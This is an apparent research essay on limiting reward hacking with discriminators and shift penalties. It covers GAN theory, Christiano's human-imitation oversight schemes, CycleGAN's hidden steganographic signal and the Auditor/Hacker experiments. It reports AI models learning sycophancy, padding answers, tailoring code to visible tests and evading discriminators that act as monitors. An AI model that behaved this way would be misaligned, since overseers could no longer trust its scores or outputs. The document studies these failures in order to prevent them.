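Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their game converges, and the proof shows what practical training lacks. For a fixed discriminator, V is a linear function of the probabilities that the policy assigns to outputs. The largest V over all discriminators is therefore a convex function of those probabilities, with a single lowest point, and small downhill steps lead there as long as the discriminator reaches its best response before each one. Subtracting the evaluator's average score adds only another linear term, so with a Jensen–Shannon penalty the argument survives. (The KL divergence is convex in the probabilities as well.)

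But the argument requires updating the probabilities directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, gives the same condition for both players, which training must be able to update directly as functions. Training a neural network instead updates its parameters, and each parameter affects the probabilities of many outputs at once. An update that makes "galactic" rarer in one kind of story can make some other word more common in another. As a function of the parameters, the objective is no longer convex, and training can stall at points that are not the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and defended using neural networks on the grounds that they work well in practice.

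Timing is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the policy had no parameters. At equilibrium, every output earns the same reward, so the policy gets no signal to move in any direction. The policy stays at equilibrium only because the discriminator raises the penalty on any output that becomes too common. If the discriminator responds late, the policy keeps drifting until it does.

The example can also show the effect of a delay in updating the discriminator. Suppose each update multiplies a type's probability by e^(0.5 × penalized score), with a KL weight of 1.2. If the discriminator is perfect and up to date, C's share rises smoothly to 6%. If the discriminator instead describes the policy as it was one update earlier, C overshoots to 13%, falls back below 5%, then settles at 6%. If it is ten updates behind, C passes 99% before the penalty starts to reduce it, and the later swings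 grow larger. The effect of a delay here depends on the product of step size and KL weight, so a heavier penalty makes the same delay more disruptive.

When Wu and colleagues trained their chord-playing model, the reward kept changing because the discriminator did. This destabilized training until they restricted when the discriminator could update.

### Early combinations of a task reward and a discriminator

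Developers were adding discriminators to other rewards well before they applied the idea to language models, though not always for the same reason.

*Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models* (Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to generate molecules as strings of characters. Half of the reward was the discriminator's output and half was a computed chemical property. Without the discriminator, training for solubility rewarded trivial strings such as "CCCCCC" and reached an average solubility of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the discriminator, the average was 0.55, but the molecules had more complex features. The paper's measure of diversity only partly supports this benefit, since it was 0.75 without a discriminator, 0.76 with the ordinary one and 0.90 with a Wasserstein critic.

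In *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) trusted the task reward, such as a signal for reaching a goal, but the policy rarely received it. They used a discriminator to reward behavior that resembled the demonstrations, which guided the policy until it found the goal. They combined the two rewards in a single minimax problem, in which the policy maximizes the task reward minus a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence and the discriminator estimates that divergence.

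*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated characters with a reward that came half from a task, such as dribbling a ball to a target, and half from a discriminator that compared their movements with recorded motion clips. The discriminator received only short transitions between poses and no information about the task, so characters could learn a style of movement from the same clips for many tasks.

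ORGAN is the closest of these to a shift penalty, because its chemical score rewarded useless outputs. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, had a correct reward but possibly imperfect demonstrations, so pulling the policy too strongly toward the demonstrations would have held it back. Developers have more reason to accept that limit on the policy when they doubt the evaluator.

### When the policy cannot match the reference data

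So far, the discriminator could detect the policy because the evaluator's score rewarded a shift. It can also detect a policy that is unable to reproduce the behavior in the reference data. *Against mimicry*, an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, gives an example. A human stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

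The developers would want the robot to succeed slowly, but the human never does, so the log density ratio of a slow success is infinite. The log ratio of a failure is only log 20, or about 3.0. A robot that minimizes the KL divergence from the human will therefore fail every time. Christiano points out that always failing would also make the robot hardest to distinguish from the human.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, written when GANs were still new, Christiano proposes that the human adapt as well. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that guesses whether Hugh or Arthur did a piece of work. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh and knows nothing else about the task. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down and stack the blocks in ten seconds, so that Arthur could succeed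 slowly and still look like Hugh.

In GAN terms, Arthur is the generator, Eva is the discriminator, and Hugh supplies the reference data. Unlike in a standard GAN, the reference data also move toward the policy as the policy moves toward them.

Christiano says that Arthur can learn whatever lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way of moving, even though both can move. The argument depends on Eva being able to tell success from failure. Suppose Arthur keeps failing at a task that Hugh always completes, so Eva can tell the two apart. Eva must then attribute each successful way of doing the task to either Hugh or Arthur. Arthur cannot find any of the ways attributed to Hugh, and Hugh cannot find any of those attributed to Arthur, or training would have continued. So when the method fails,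 there was no way for both to do the task without Eva telling them apart.

In the three-part loop above, training favors whatever raises the evaluator's score, whether it is a good answer or an exploit. Arthur is instead trained to choose actions that Eva can't tell apart from Hugh's. In the version that Christiano describes for everyday use, the system carries out most of Arthur's actions without review. Occasionally it pauses, Hugh proposes an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. If she is right, she gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1. If she is wrong, she loses 1 and Arthur gains 1. Only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Christiano concludes that a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely than under a method that maximizes results.

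He adds another safeguard. Hugh would almost never choose a catastrophic action, so Eva will attribute such an action to Arthur if it can recognize one. Arthur's training then discourages these actions, and the system can also refuse any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

This approach relies heavily on Eva's judgment. Arthur is still being optimized, but now to influence Eva's guess, so a harmful action that Eva mistakes for Hugh's counts as a success for Arthur. Christiano notes that experience with GANs shows the need to keep Eva and Arthur at roughly equal strength.

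Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to imitate Arthur. Christiano suggests making this possible through detailed feedback, a transparent model, or explanations that Eva learns to give. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates the need with a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva may learn to label whoever collects a star as human. Arthur then spends the game trying to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have scored as many as Hugh by other means. If Hugh can see Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars, and Eva has to find a different rule.

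The same essay warns against training Eva only against Arthur's latest strategy, because the two could cycle through strategies forever, with Eva losing every time. One remedy is to train Eva against all the strategies Arthur has used so far, weighted equally, and to reward Eva for being unpredictable. Peng and colleagues do something similar to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch of movements. They store the character's earlier movements and train the discriminator on samples of them.

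Training the discriminator on stored outputs makes a shift penalty less accurate, because the discriminator then compares the reference data with outputs from a mixture of past policies. If C makes up 1% of the reference data, 46% of current outputs and only 10% of the stored ones, the estimated density ratio is 10 instead of 46.

### Flaws that remain in the overseer

Christiano later returned to the subject in an online exchange about training that exploits weaknesses in an overseer, the person or system that judges an AI's actions. He thought that a KL limit keeping the policy close to an imitation of humans might help, as might a halfway approach, though both seemed tricky. His bigger concern was that developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because searching many possible actions for the one the overseer rates highest is a powerful method, and a system that could not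 use it after training would struggle to compete.

The three-output example supports his claim. The policy with a KL weight of 1.2 produces C only 6% of the time. Suppose that after training, developers draw 16 outputs for each request and keep the highest-scoring one. About 66% of the time, at least one of the 16 will be a C, and the developers will keep it. The penalty limited how often the policy produces C, but the evaluator still gives C a score of 3.

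The other participant replied that a search run by the overseer is probably safer than the search during reinforcement learning. An overseer knows the particular situation, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid those likely to trigger a flaw, whereas developers must set training safeguards in advance for every situation. Considering fewer candidates would help in the example. With four draws instead of 16, the evaluator picks C 23% of the time, a large improvement but still almost four times the policy's own rate.

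A commenter in another forum discussion suggested an evaluator that can reject outputs without scoring them. It would imitate a skeptical human who quickly discards anything they don't understand, so it would discard anything outside its training distribution. The commenter had no detailed design and acknowledged that the idea might fail in some obvious way. The proposal resembles the safe region that Seo and colleagues built for robots, except that the cut-off is part of the evaluator, so it still applies when developers search for high scores after training. As with any cut-off, if it accepts outputs as rare as C, the evaluator would still give C the highest score of the three.

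## How a policy can pass as ordinary data and still exploit the evaluator

A shift penalty can fail to stop an exploit for three reasons, each requiring a different fix. First, the discriminator may not detect what distinguishes the exploit from ordinary outputs, so the policy moves away from the reference data without being penalized (an *undetected shift*). Second, the exploit may already occur in the reference data, so the policy can produce it more often while staying within the shift that the penalty allows. Third, the exploit may raise the score by more than the penalty lowers it, so the policy keeps producing it even though the discriminator detects it.

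Only undetected shift requires a flaw in the discriminator. Exploits can also survive when every density ratio is exactly right.

### Exploits that survive a perfect discriminator

Under a KL penalty of weight w, an output's final frequency is proportional to its reference frequency times e^(score/w). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that if two images are equally common in the reference data, which one becomes more common depends only on their scores. An image that scores two points higher becomes about 5 times as common as the other at w = 1.2 and 55 times as common at w = 0.5, whether or not it is the better image.

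The damage depends on how common the exploit is in the reference data. In the three-output example, where C makes up only 1% of the reference data, a KL penalty of weight 1.2 held C to 6%, and average true value rose slightly. If C had made up 3% of the reference data and A 58%, the same penalty would let C reach 17%, and average true value would fall from 0.52 to 0.29. A weight of 5 would hold C to 5%, but training would leave average true value unchanged at 0.52.

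Flattery and long-windedness are exploits that can pass as ordinary data, because ordinary answers already contain some of both. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against an evaluator fitted to human preferences. A KL penalty slowed the growth of both habits but did not stop it. The model's rate of sycophancy, measured by testing whether it stuck to correct answers when the user disagreed, was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training without a penalty, and 53.8% after training with the KL penalty. In a separate task, average answer length grew from 142 tokens to 341 without the penalty and 261 with it.

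An exploit whose reward outweighs its penalty is easier to deal with, because increasing the penalty's weight helps, as does using a penalty that grows faster with the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues probably saw this kind of exploit in the language-model run that ended in reward hacking despite a KL penalty. They used exact density ratios, so discriminator error could not have been responsible.

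### When the discriminator cannot tell A from C

Now suppose the discriminator can distinguish B from the other two types but cannot distinguish A from C. In the reference data, 61% of outputs are either A or C, and 39% are B. A policy that replaces every A with a C produces 61% C and 39% B, so the proportions the discriminator can measure are unchanged. The discriminator's accuracy is 50%, its estimated log density ratio is zero for every output, and the penalty is therefore zero. The average score rises from 0.63 to 1.83, and the average true value falls from 0.58 to −1.22.

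Changing the KL weight doesn't solve this. With a weight of 1.2, the policy produces C even more often, 95% of the time, because it also gains by replacing B with C. As the weight increases, C's share falls toward 61% but never below it.

The policy with 61% C has a true χ² divergence of 36.6, but its measured divergence is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the change in true value is at least

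(g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r,

where g is the gain in score, r is the correlation between score and true value over the reference data, and χ² is the divergence. Both changes are measured in standard deviations over the reference data. In the example, g is 2.22 and r is 0.585. With the measured divergence, the lower bound is a rise of 3.8 standard deviations. That would put the average at 2.67, although no output in the example is worth more than 1. True value actually falls by 3.3 standard deviations. With the true divergence, the lower bound is −4.6, which does not guarantee any improvement.

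### Why a limited discriminator understates the shift

The error in the example goes in a predictable direction. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, extended GAN training to a whole family of divergences by writing each one as the result of a search. For χ², the search looks for a function T that assigns a number to every output and makes this quantity as large as possible:

(average of T over the policy's outputs) − (average of T + T²/4 over the reference data).

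The largest possible value is the χ² divergence, and only T = 2(p/q − 1) reaches it, where p/q is the true density ratio. If the discriminator's network can't compute this function, the discriminator underestimates the divergence. In the example, the best T is −2 for A, 0 for B and 120 for C, which gives 36.6. If a discriminator has to assign A and C the same number, its best T is 0 everywhere, which gives 0.

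If the discriminator overstated the divergence, the policy would stay closer to the reference data than necessary and improve less. Understating the divergence is more dangerous because it makes an exploit look safe.

Nowozin and colleagues measured the gap on an easy problem, fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several. For all five divergences they tried, the discriminator's estimate after training was below the smallest divergence that any bell curve could achieve. The gaps were modest. For χ², the estimate was 0.638 and the exact minimum was 0.646. On this one-dimensional data, a discriminator with two layers of 64 units was close to adequate.

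The inequality applies to averages over the full distributions, but a discriminator trained on few samples can memorize them and overstate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different estimate, which averages the density ratios from a classifier trained with the logistic loss. This estimate can err in either direction, but it is also zero when the classifier cannot tell A from C.

### Differences that no discriminator of a given size can detect

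In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a discriminator can miss a very large shift. Their result covers a policy that produces only a fixed set of m outputs, drawn at random from the reference distribution, each equally often. If the discriminator has N parameters and m exceeds roughly N/ε² (ignoring constants and logarithms), no setting of those parameters makes its average output differ by more than ε between the policy and the reference distribution. The reference distribution might contain practically unlimited variety, almost all of which the policy would have dropped.

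The proof works because a network with N parameters can compute only a limited number of substantially different functions, so a large enough random sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once. More reference data does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

Making the discriminator more powerful creates the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues show that for a high-dimensional Gaussian, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum. An unrestricted discriminator could therefore perfectly separate two samples from the same distribution.

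Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real image generators lack variety. By the birthday paradox, if a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. A program picked out the most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers inspected them by eye. For a widely used GAN trained on photographs of celebrities, a batch of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests the GAN could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, compared with more than 200,000 in the training set. Memorization was not the cause, because the duplicated faces were not copies of training images. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, as the theory suggests, although Arora and Zhang call this test crude.

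Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) later covered much larger discriminators in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They used pseudorandom generators, which are functions that stretch a short random input into a longer output that looks random to any efficient test. If a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers generally believe, then small networks with a fixed number of layers can produce distributions that are far from the target but that no discriminator can detect if its size grows only polynomially with the generator's input. Such a discriminator may still be far bigger than the generator. They also built one such generator, and a discriminator trained by standard methods could not tell its output from truly random data. But they designed the generator for this purpose, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find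 anything similar.

Results are more hopeful for discriminators designed around a particular generator. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proved that for some families of generators, a moderately sized discriminator can certify that two distributions are close. A one-layer network is enough for bell curves, while generators that are invertible neural networks need a discriminator with one more layer than the generator. They also found that a well-trained discriminator can often still recognize a finished GAN's output, and they suspect that the lack of variety in GAN output comes more from incomplete training than from limits on what discriminators can learn. However, their proofs mostly assume that the reference data could have come from the same family of generators, and nobody has shown that this holds for human-written stories.

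None of these theorems involves an evaluator. A policy can lose most of its variety without exploiting the evaluator. For example, a policy that outputs only a random sample of the reference data would get nearly the same average score as the full data. If the discriminator's network can compute the evaluator's score, the result of Arora and colleagues even helps the developer, because a policy that no setting of the discriminator can detect must have almost the same average score as the reference data. An undetected exploit requires a feature that raises the score and that the discriminator misses.

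### A signal hidden in a map

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documents a generator that used a feature of this kind to satisfy a second objective. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. CycleGAN trains two networks together, in this case one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and another that turned the maps back into photographs. Two discriminators pushed the generated images to look like real maps and real photographs. A separate objective rewarded the networks for recovering the original photograph after the round trip.

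The recovered photographs were almost identical to the originals, even though an ordinary map omits most of what a photograph contains. One original showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map had only solid gray there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction because the first network had encoded them in faint variations between neighboring pixels. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or saving it as a compressed JPEG, did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, they found fine detail in the generated map that was missing from a real one. A classifier could therefore have learned the difference, but training against the discriminator had not removed the signal from the maps.

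In this experiment, the discriminators correspond to the shift penalty and the recovery objective corresponds to the evaluator's score. The comparison is imperfect because the network that read the maps was still being trained and became more sensitive to the hidden signal over time, which a frozen evaluator would not. Chu and colleagues also froze that network and adjusted a map's pixels until the network produced a photograph of their choice. This worked for almost any map, with changes too faint to notice. But earlier training had already made the network unusually sensitive, and their paper cites work on another type of image model in which similar attacks required visible changes.

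Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes the same risk for a system trained to imitate people. The discriminator can catch an imitator that fails at Sudoku, because solutions are easy to check and people in this example always solve the puzzles, but it may miss one that hides messages in its photographs of cat drawings. The page compares this with training a model to assign high probability to people's actual answers, which involves no discriminator and creates no incentive to hide anything. However, a developer can't easily tell when such a model is doing badly in absolute terms.

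### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

A discriminator can also be highly accurate and still provide little protection. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate 100 human demonstrations of tasks such as lifting a red block. When they added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator, which received camera images, memorized where the blocks started in each demonstration and reached perfect accuracy. The robot could not change the starting positions, so it got no useful guidance from the discriminator's reward and failed to learn the task.

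Two further tests support this explanation. When Żołna and colleagues started the robot's attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the robot did much better. They also recorded 25 new human demonstrations, which the discriminator classified as the robot's.

This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, a clumsy robot is easy to recognize by its movements. As it moves more like a person, its movements become less useful for telling the two apart, and the discriminator has to rely on whatever else differs.

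The same fault would weaken a shift penalty, although these robots had no evaluator to exploit. If the discriminator can already identify every policy output from an irrelevant feature, its training loss is close to zero, and learning to recognize an exploit would barely lower it. The discriminator may then give every policy output about the same large penalty, so using the exploit would not increase the penalty.

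Żołna and colleagues remedied this by collecting images that could differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first 10 frames of each episode, when the robot or person had barely moved. Whenever the discriminator could tell the two sources apart on these images, training pushed it to unlearn the difference. With this change, the robots matched or exceeded the demonstrators on the tasks tested. The method requires developers to know where irrelevant differences will appear, which is harder with text than with the opening frames of a video. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) addresses the same problem by trying to steer the discriminator toward features that remain predictive outside the training set. According to the paper, a policy guided by the wrong features may settle into meaningless behavior.

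### Checking the discriminator against the score

Developers can sometimes expose an undetected shift with scores they already have. Let Δ be the policy's average score minus the reference data's average score, and let R be the width of the range that contains all the scores. For any threshold in that range, developers can compare the share of policy outputs that score above it with the share of reference outputs that do. Averaged over all thresholds in the range, the policy's share minus the reference share is exactly Δ/R, so at least one threshold must give a difference of Δ/R or more.

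That threshold is already a classifier. It attributes outputs above the line to the policy and the rest to the reference data. On equal numbers of outputs from each source, its accuracy is at least

½ + Δ/(2R).

When the policy replaces every A with a C, Δ is 1.2 and R is 3, so some classifier must reach at least 70% accuracy. A score threshold between 1 and 3 reaches 80%, because 61% of the policy's outputs and only 1% of the reference outputs score above it. A discriminator at 50% has therefore missed the shift. In general, if the score has risen a lot while the discriminator is at chance, there is a shift it hasn't detected.

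The derivation is one case of a more general connection between classification and differences in averages. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) relates the accuracy of the best possible classifier to the largest difference in averages that any bounded function can produce, and generalizes this difference to restricted sets of functions. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) derives similar connections for several distances, including the Wasserstein distance.

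The check can only show that the discriminator is missing a difference it should detect. An accuracy above the bound does not show that the discriminator works, because it may have learned an irrelevant difference, as with the block positions. A failed check also does not prove that the policy found an exploit, since a real improvement that raised the score should also be detectable.

A few extreme scores can make the bound useless. If the scores in the example ranged over 30 points instead of 3, the same gain would guarantee an accuracy of only 52%. Developers can avoid this by trying thresholds directly and measuring the best one's accuracy on fresh samples.

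Statisticians use the same idea to test whether two samples share a distribution, by training a classifier to separate them and checking whether it beats chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) discusses using such tests to measure how faithful a generative model's samples are. But in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016) found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected real differences less often than tests that compared the data directly. One possible reason they examined is that accuracy only counts right and wrong answers. Discriminator accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stayed close to the reference data.

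### Giving the discriminator what the evaluator uses

What a discriminator can detect depends partly on its input. Wu and colleagues give theirs only the chords, not the melody they accompany, so it cannot detect chords that are ordinary in themselves but wrong for the melody. Their coherence reward scores how well the chords fit the melody, but if it overrated some mismatch, the discriminator would not correct the error.

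A simple repair is to add the evaluator's score to the discriminator's inputs. The discriminator can then easily learn the threshold classifier, and in the example it can separate A from C because they score 1 and 3. The policy can no longer raise its average score without changing something the discriminator receives.

An output's high score does not show whether its true value is also high. Suppose the reference data also contained 1% of a type D, with a score of 3 and a true value of 3. C and D would have the same score and the same density ratio, so they would become equally common under any of the penalties in the example.

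Beigi and colleagues raise the same difficulty and give their classifier, the Auditor, more information. It receives the numbers in the evaluator's last internal layer, from which the evaluator computes its score. They train it against a second language model, the Hacker, which earns the evaluator's score plus a term that is higher when the Auditor rates a response as genuine. The Auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred to a rejected alternative. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses, filtered to keep those that outscore the preferred response but whose internal representation doesn't differ from the rejected response's in the way the preferred response's does. The Auditor therefore learns to recognize suspicious gains in score, a narrower task than detecting every shift.

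When Beigi and colleagues used the finished Auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses, the sycophancy rate was 36.4%, only slightly above the 34.1% before reinforcement learning. The model also scored 78.6 for helpfulness, compared with 70.1 under the KL penalty. An alternative based on disagreement between evaluators had a higher sycophancy rate of 47.6%, which the researchers attribute to biases the evaluators shared because they were trained on the same data. The Auditor method requires a ground-truth measure to confirm that the preferred responses are good, and many developers could not provide one.

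*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also uses the evaluator's internal representation, but without a discriminator, so there is no second network to train against the policy. It measures how far each response lies from the starting model's responses in that representation, relative to their usual spread, and penalizes large distances. The evaluator's training discards information that doesn't help predict human preferences, so the policy can change in ways unrelated to those preferences with little penalty. But if the evaluator has wrongly learned to ignore something, neither the score nor the penalty will react to it.

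Wang and colleagues' survey gives the example of a flawed evaluator that may assign the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the evaluator also represents the two identically, a discriminator that uses only the evaluator's features cannot tell them apart. Equal scores give the policy no reason to avoid the fabricated argument, which may be easier to produce. A discriminator that also receives the output itself is more likely to detect a shift from proofs to fabrications.

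### Would a stronger discriminator find the exploit?

Weak discriminators explain some undetected shift, but perhaps not all of it. Many exploits are crude, and a simple word count would have caught "galactic". The accuracy bound also proves that any large gain in score requires a detectable shift. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) provides experimental evidence that classifiers can detect small shifts. It tested them on images from diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, that were very close to real images by a standard measure of distance. Most of the classifiers separated the generated images from real ones with more than 98% accuracy, and with 50,000 images from each source, accuracy exceeded 99.5%. If weak discriminators were the whole explanation, a strong one that keeps training on the policy's latest outputs should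 find any exploit large enough to matter.

But nobody trained those image generators to evade the classifiers, whereas a shift penalty trains the policy toward whatever the discriminator misses. In the example, suppose the discriminator recognizes 99% of C's but cannot distinguish the remaining 1% from A. These undetectable C's make up only one in 10,000 reference outputs. With a KL weight of 1.2, the trained policy still produces C 95% of the time, nearly always in the undetectable form.

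The rarity of that form mainly delays the result. In the idealized model of training, the undetectable C's take about twice as much training to overtake A as they would if the discriminator missed every C. A real policy also has to produce such an output before training can reinforce it. In the story-writing experiment by Baldo and colleagues, 200 steps produced about 100,000 stories, so a variant that occurs once in 10,000 stories would have appeared about ten times even if training had never made it more common.

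A retrained discriminator may learn to recognize the variant once it becomes common, but the policy may then find another. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Baldo and colleagues found that retraining the evaluator on the exploits they had discovered did not prevent reward hacking. Their method adds specific penalties during training, which they acknowledge can't act before an exploit appears. This evidence concerns evaluators and hand-targeted penalties, so it supports the worry about discriminators only by analogy.

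The worry is much weaker if the discriminator also receives the evaluator's score. To go undetected, C would have to score like an ordinary output, so the policy would gain nothing by producing it. The distribution of scores is also far easier to learn than the distribution of stories, so developers can probably prevent most undetected shifts that raise the score. Exploits like sycophancy would remain, because the discriminator detects them as well as any other change but cannot distinguish them from improvements.

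In an online discussion of imitation learning, one participant suggested giving the discriminator access to the imitator's internal states. A discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should then be able to notice a harmful plan, because noticing the plan should be no harder than devising it. Another participant doubted that such an idealized discriminator would be available in time for practical use.

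There is very little direct evidence of undetected shift when the evaluator is a model of human judges. CycleGAN's second objective was to reconstruct photographs, the robot experiments had no evaluator, and the coherence reward that Wu and colleagues used did not come from human ratings. The evidence is better for exploits that were already common, since sycophancy grew under a KL penalty with an evaluator fitted to human preferences.

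Beigi and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because their Hacker learns to raise the score while avoiding detection. Their Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy. It was less effective in a coding task, where the model could cheat by tailoring its program to the visible tests. Cheating rose from 3.8% in the starting model to 18.4% in the model trained with the Auditor. The Auditor may have missed those solutions, or it may have reduced their reward too little to stop the model from producing them. The cheating rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

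## Frozen and retrained discriminators

Developers can freeze the discriminator before the policy trains against it, or keep training it on the policy's new outputs. Freezing takes less compute and gives the policy a fixed reward. But a frozen discriminator is a fixed learned reward like the evaluator, and the policy can exploit it in the same way.

### How a frozen discriminator goes out of date

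If people judged the starting policy's own outputs, the policy and the reference data start with the same distribution, so a discriminator frozen at that point gives every output a log density ratio of zero. The penalty therefore stays at zero, and the policy in the three-output example goes on to produce only C.

Developers could instead fit the discriminator to a policy that has already learned the exploit. Suppose they train without a penalty until the policy produces 50% A, 4% B and 46% C, then fit a perfect discriminator to its outputs and freeze it. The log density ratios are −0.18 for A, −2.18 for B and 3.82 for C. The developers restart from the reference data and subtract 1.2 times these ratios from the scores. C's penalized score is −1.58, which removes the exploit. But B's is 2.62, higher than A's 1.22, because the earlier policy produced so little B. The discriminator is frozen,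 so these scores never change. The policy ends up producing only B, and true value falls from 0.58 to 0.

Changing the weight doesn't help, because the policy ends up with only C at any weight below 0.5 and only B at any weight above it. A retrained discriminator would have lowered B's reward as B became more common, and the policy would have settled at 73% A, 21% B and 6% C.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) retrain the discriminator because one fitted only to the initial policy can reward cues that no longer separate the policy's answers from human or expert demonstrations.

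Outputs that the earlier policy never produced are even harder for a frozen discriminator to score. If they are also missing from the reference data, the discriminator has no training examples of them and must extrapolate. Reinforcement learning then favors the outputs for which the resulting penalty is too low. A retrained discriminator receives examples of such outputs once the policy starts producing them.

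### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The clearest experiment on this question comes from Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation. They trained five smaller student models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to imitate the answers of a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a single score. A pairwise Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and the student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer.

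In the frozen version, Chi and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then held the student fixed, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes, and froze the discriminator. When the student trained against this fixed reward, it began to exploit it after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329. Students trained only by imitation also averaged between 318 and 329 tokens, so the discriminator's training data probably included few answers close to 1,300 tokens.

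In the retrained version, the student and the discriminator trained together for one warm-up pass and two adversarial passes, about 2,400 steps in all. Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking. The largest student scored 52.1 in GPT-4o's grading, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

The student's answers did get longer, however, averaging 439 tokens on the main test set, up from 322 before training. This is far below 1,300, but the student had moved away from the teacher's typical length. Chi and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the reported averages may understate the drift during training.

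The warm-up turned out to matter a great deal. Chi and colleagues removed it from each model separately, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Training | Score on the main test set | Average score on three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

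When the student had no warm-up, its answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could easily separate them, which Chi and colleagues think weakened the training. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up gave a worse result than imitation alone, which they attribute to an imbalance between the two models that left the discriminator unable to give informative feedback. A 3-billion-parameter student's score also fell, from 48.9 to 47.8, when it trained against a larger discriminator with 7 billion parameters.

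Other researchers have since found the method less effective when the student starts far from its teacher. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it improved the student less than the other methods that train on a student's own answers. The paper tentatively suggests that the discriminator quickly learned to tell student answers from teacher answers and then barely distinguished one student answer from another.

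The method has no separate evaluator, so the policy was exploiting the discriminator itself when it produced the long answers. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a frozen discriminator, and retraining the discriminator can prevent this for a while. A policy that is also rewarded for exploiting a fixed evaluator may be harder to restrain than a pure imitator, because that reward keeps pushing it away from the reference data.

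### When a frozen discriminator can be enough

Retraining isn't always necessary in principle. Let p₀ be the policy on which developers trained the discriminator, p the current policy and q the reference distribution. For any output,

log(p/q) = log(p/p₀) + log(p₀/q).

The frozen discriminator estimates the last term. For a language model, the training program can compute log(p/p₀) exactly from token probabilities, as in an ordinary KL penalty toward the starting model. Adding the two terms with equal weight gives the correct penalty for the current policy, however far it has moved. In the example, adding the exact term to the frozen penalty of weight 1.2 brings the policy to the same end point as retraining the discriminator.

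Chi and colleagues gave their KL term a weight of only 0.001, far too small to make this correction. Beltran-Velez and colleagues, by contrast, combined a discriminator trained once for each image generator with a KL penalty toward that generator. With an exact discriminator and equal weights, the formula implies that training would end at the distribution of real images. Image quality improved greatly, which shows that a frozen discriminator can work under such a constraint.

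The frozen discriminator's estimate is again least reliable for outputs that were rare in both of its training samples. The KL term penalizes such outputs if p₀ gave them low probability, but a large enough error in the estimate can outweigh the KL penalty.

Restricting what the policy can do also helps keep it from exploiting the discriminator. In *ASE* (2022), simulated characters first learned a set of natural movements with a discriminator. For new tasks, a second policy only chose among these learned skills, and the frozen discriminator supplied part of its reward. *ASE* notes that policies often exploit the quirks of a frozen discriminator, but reports that limiting the characters to learned skills largely eliminated this.

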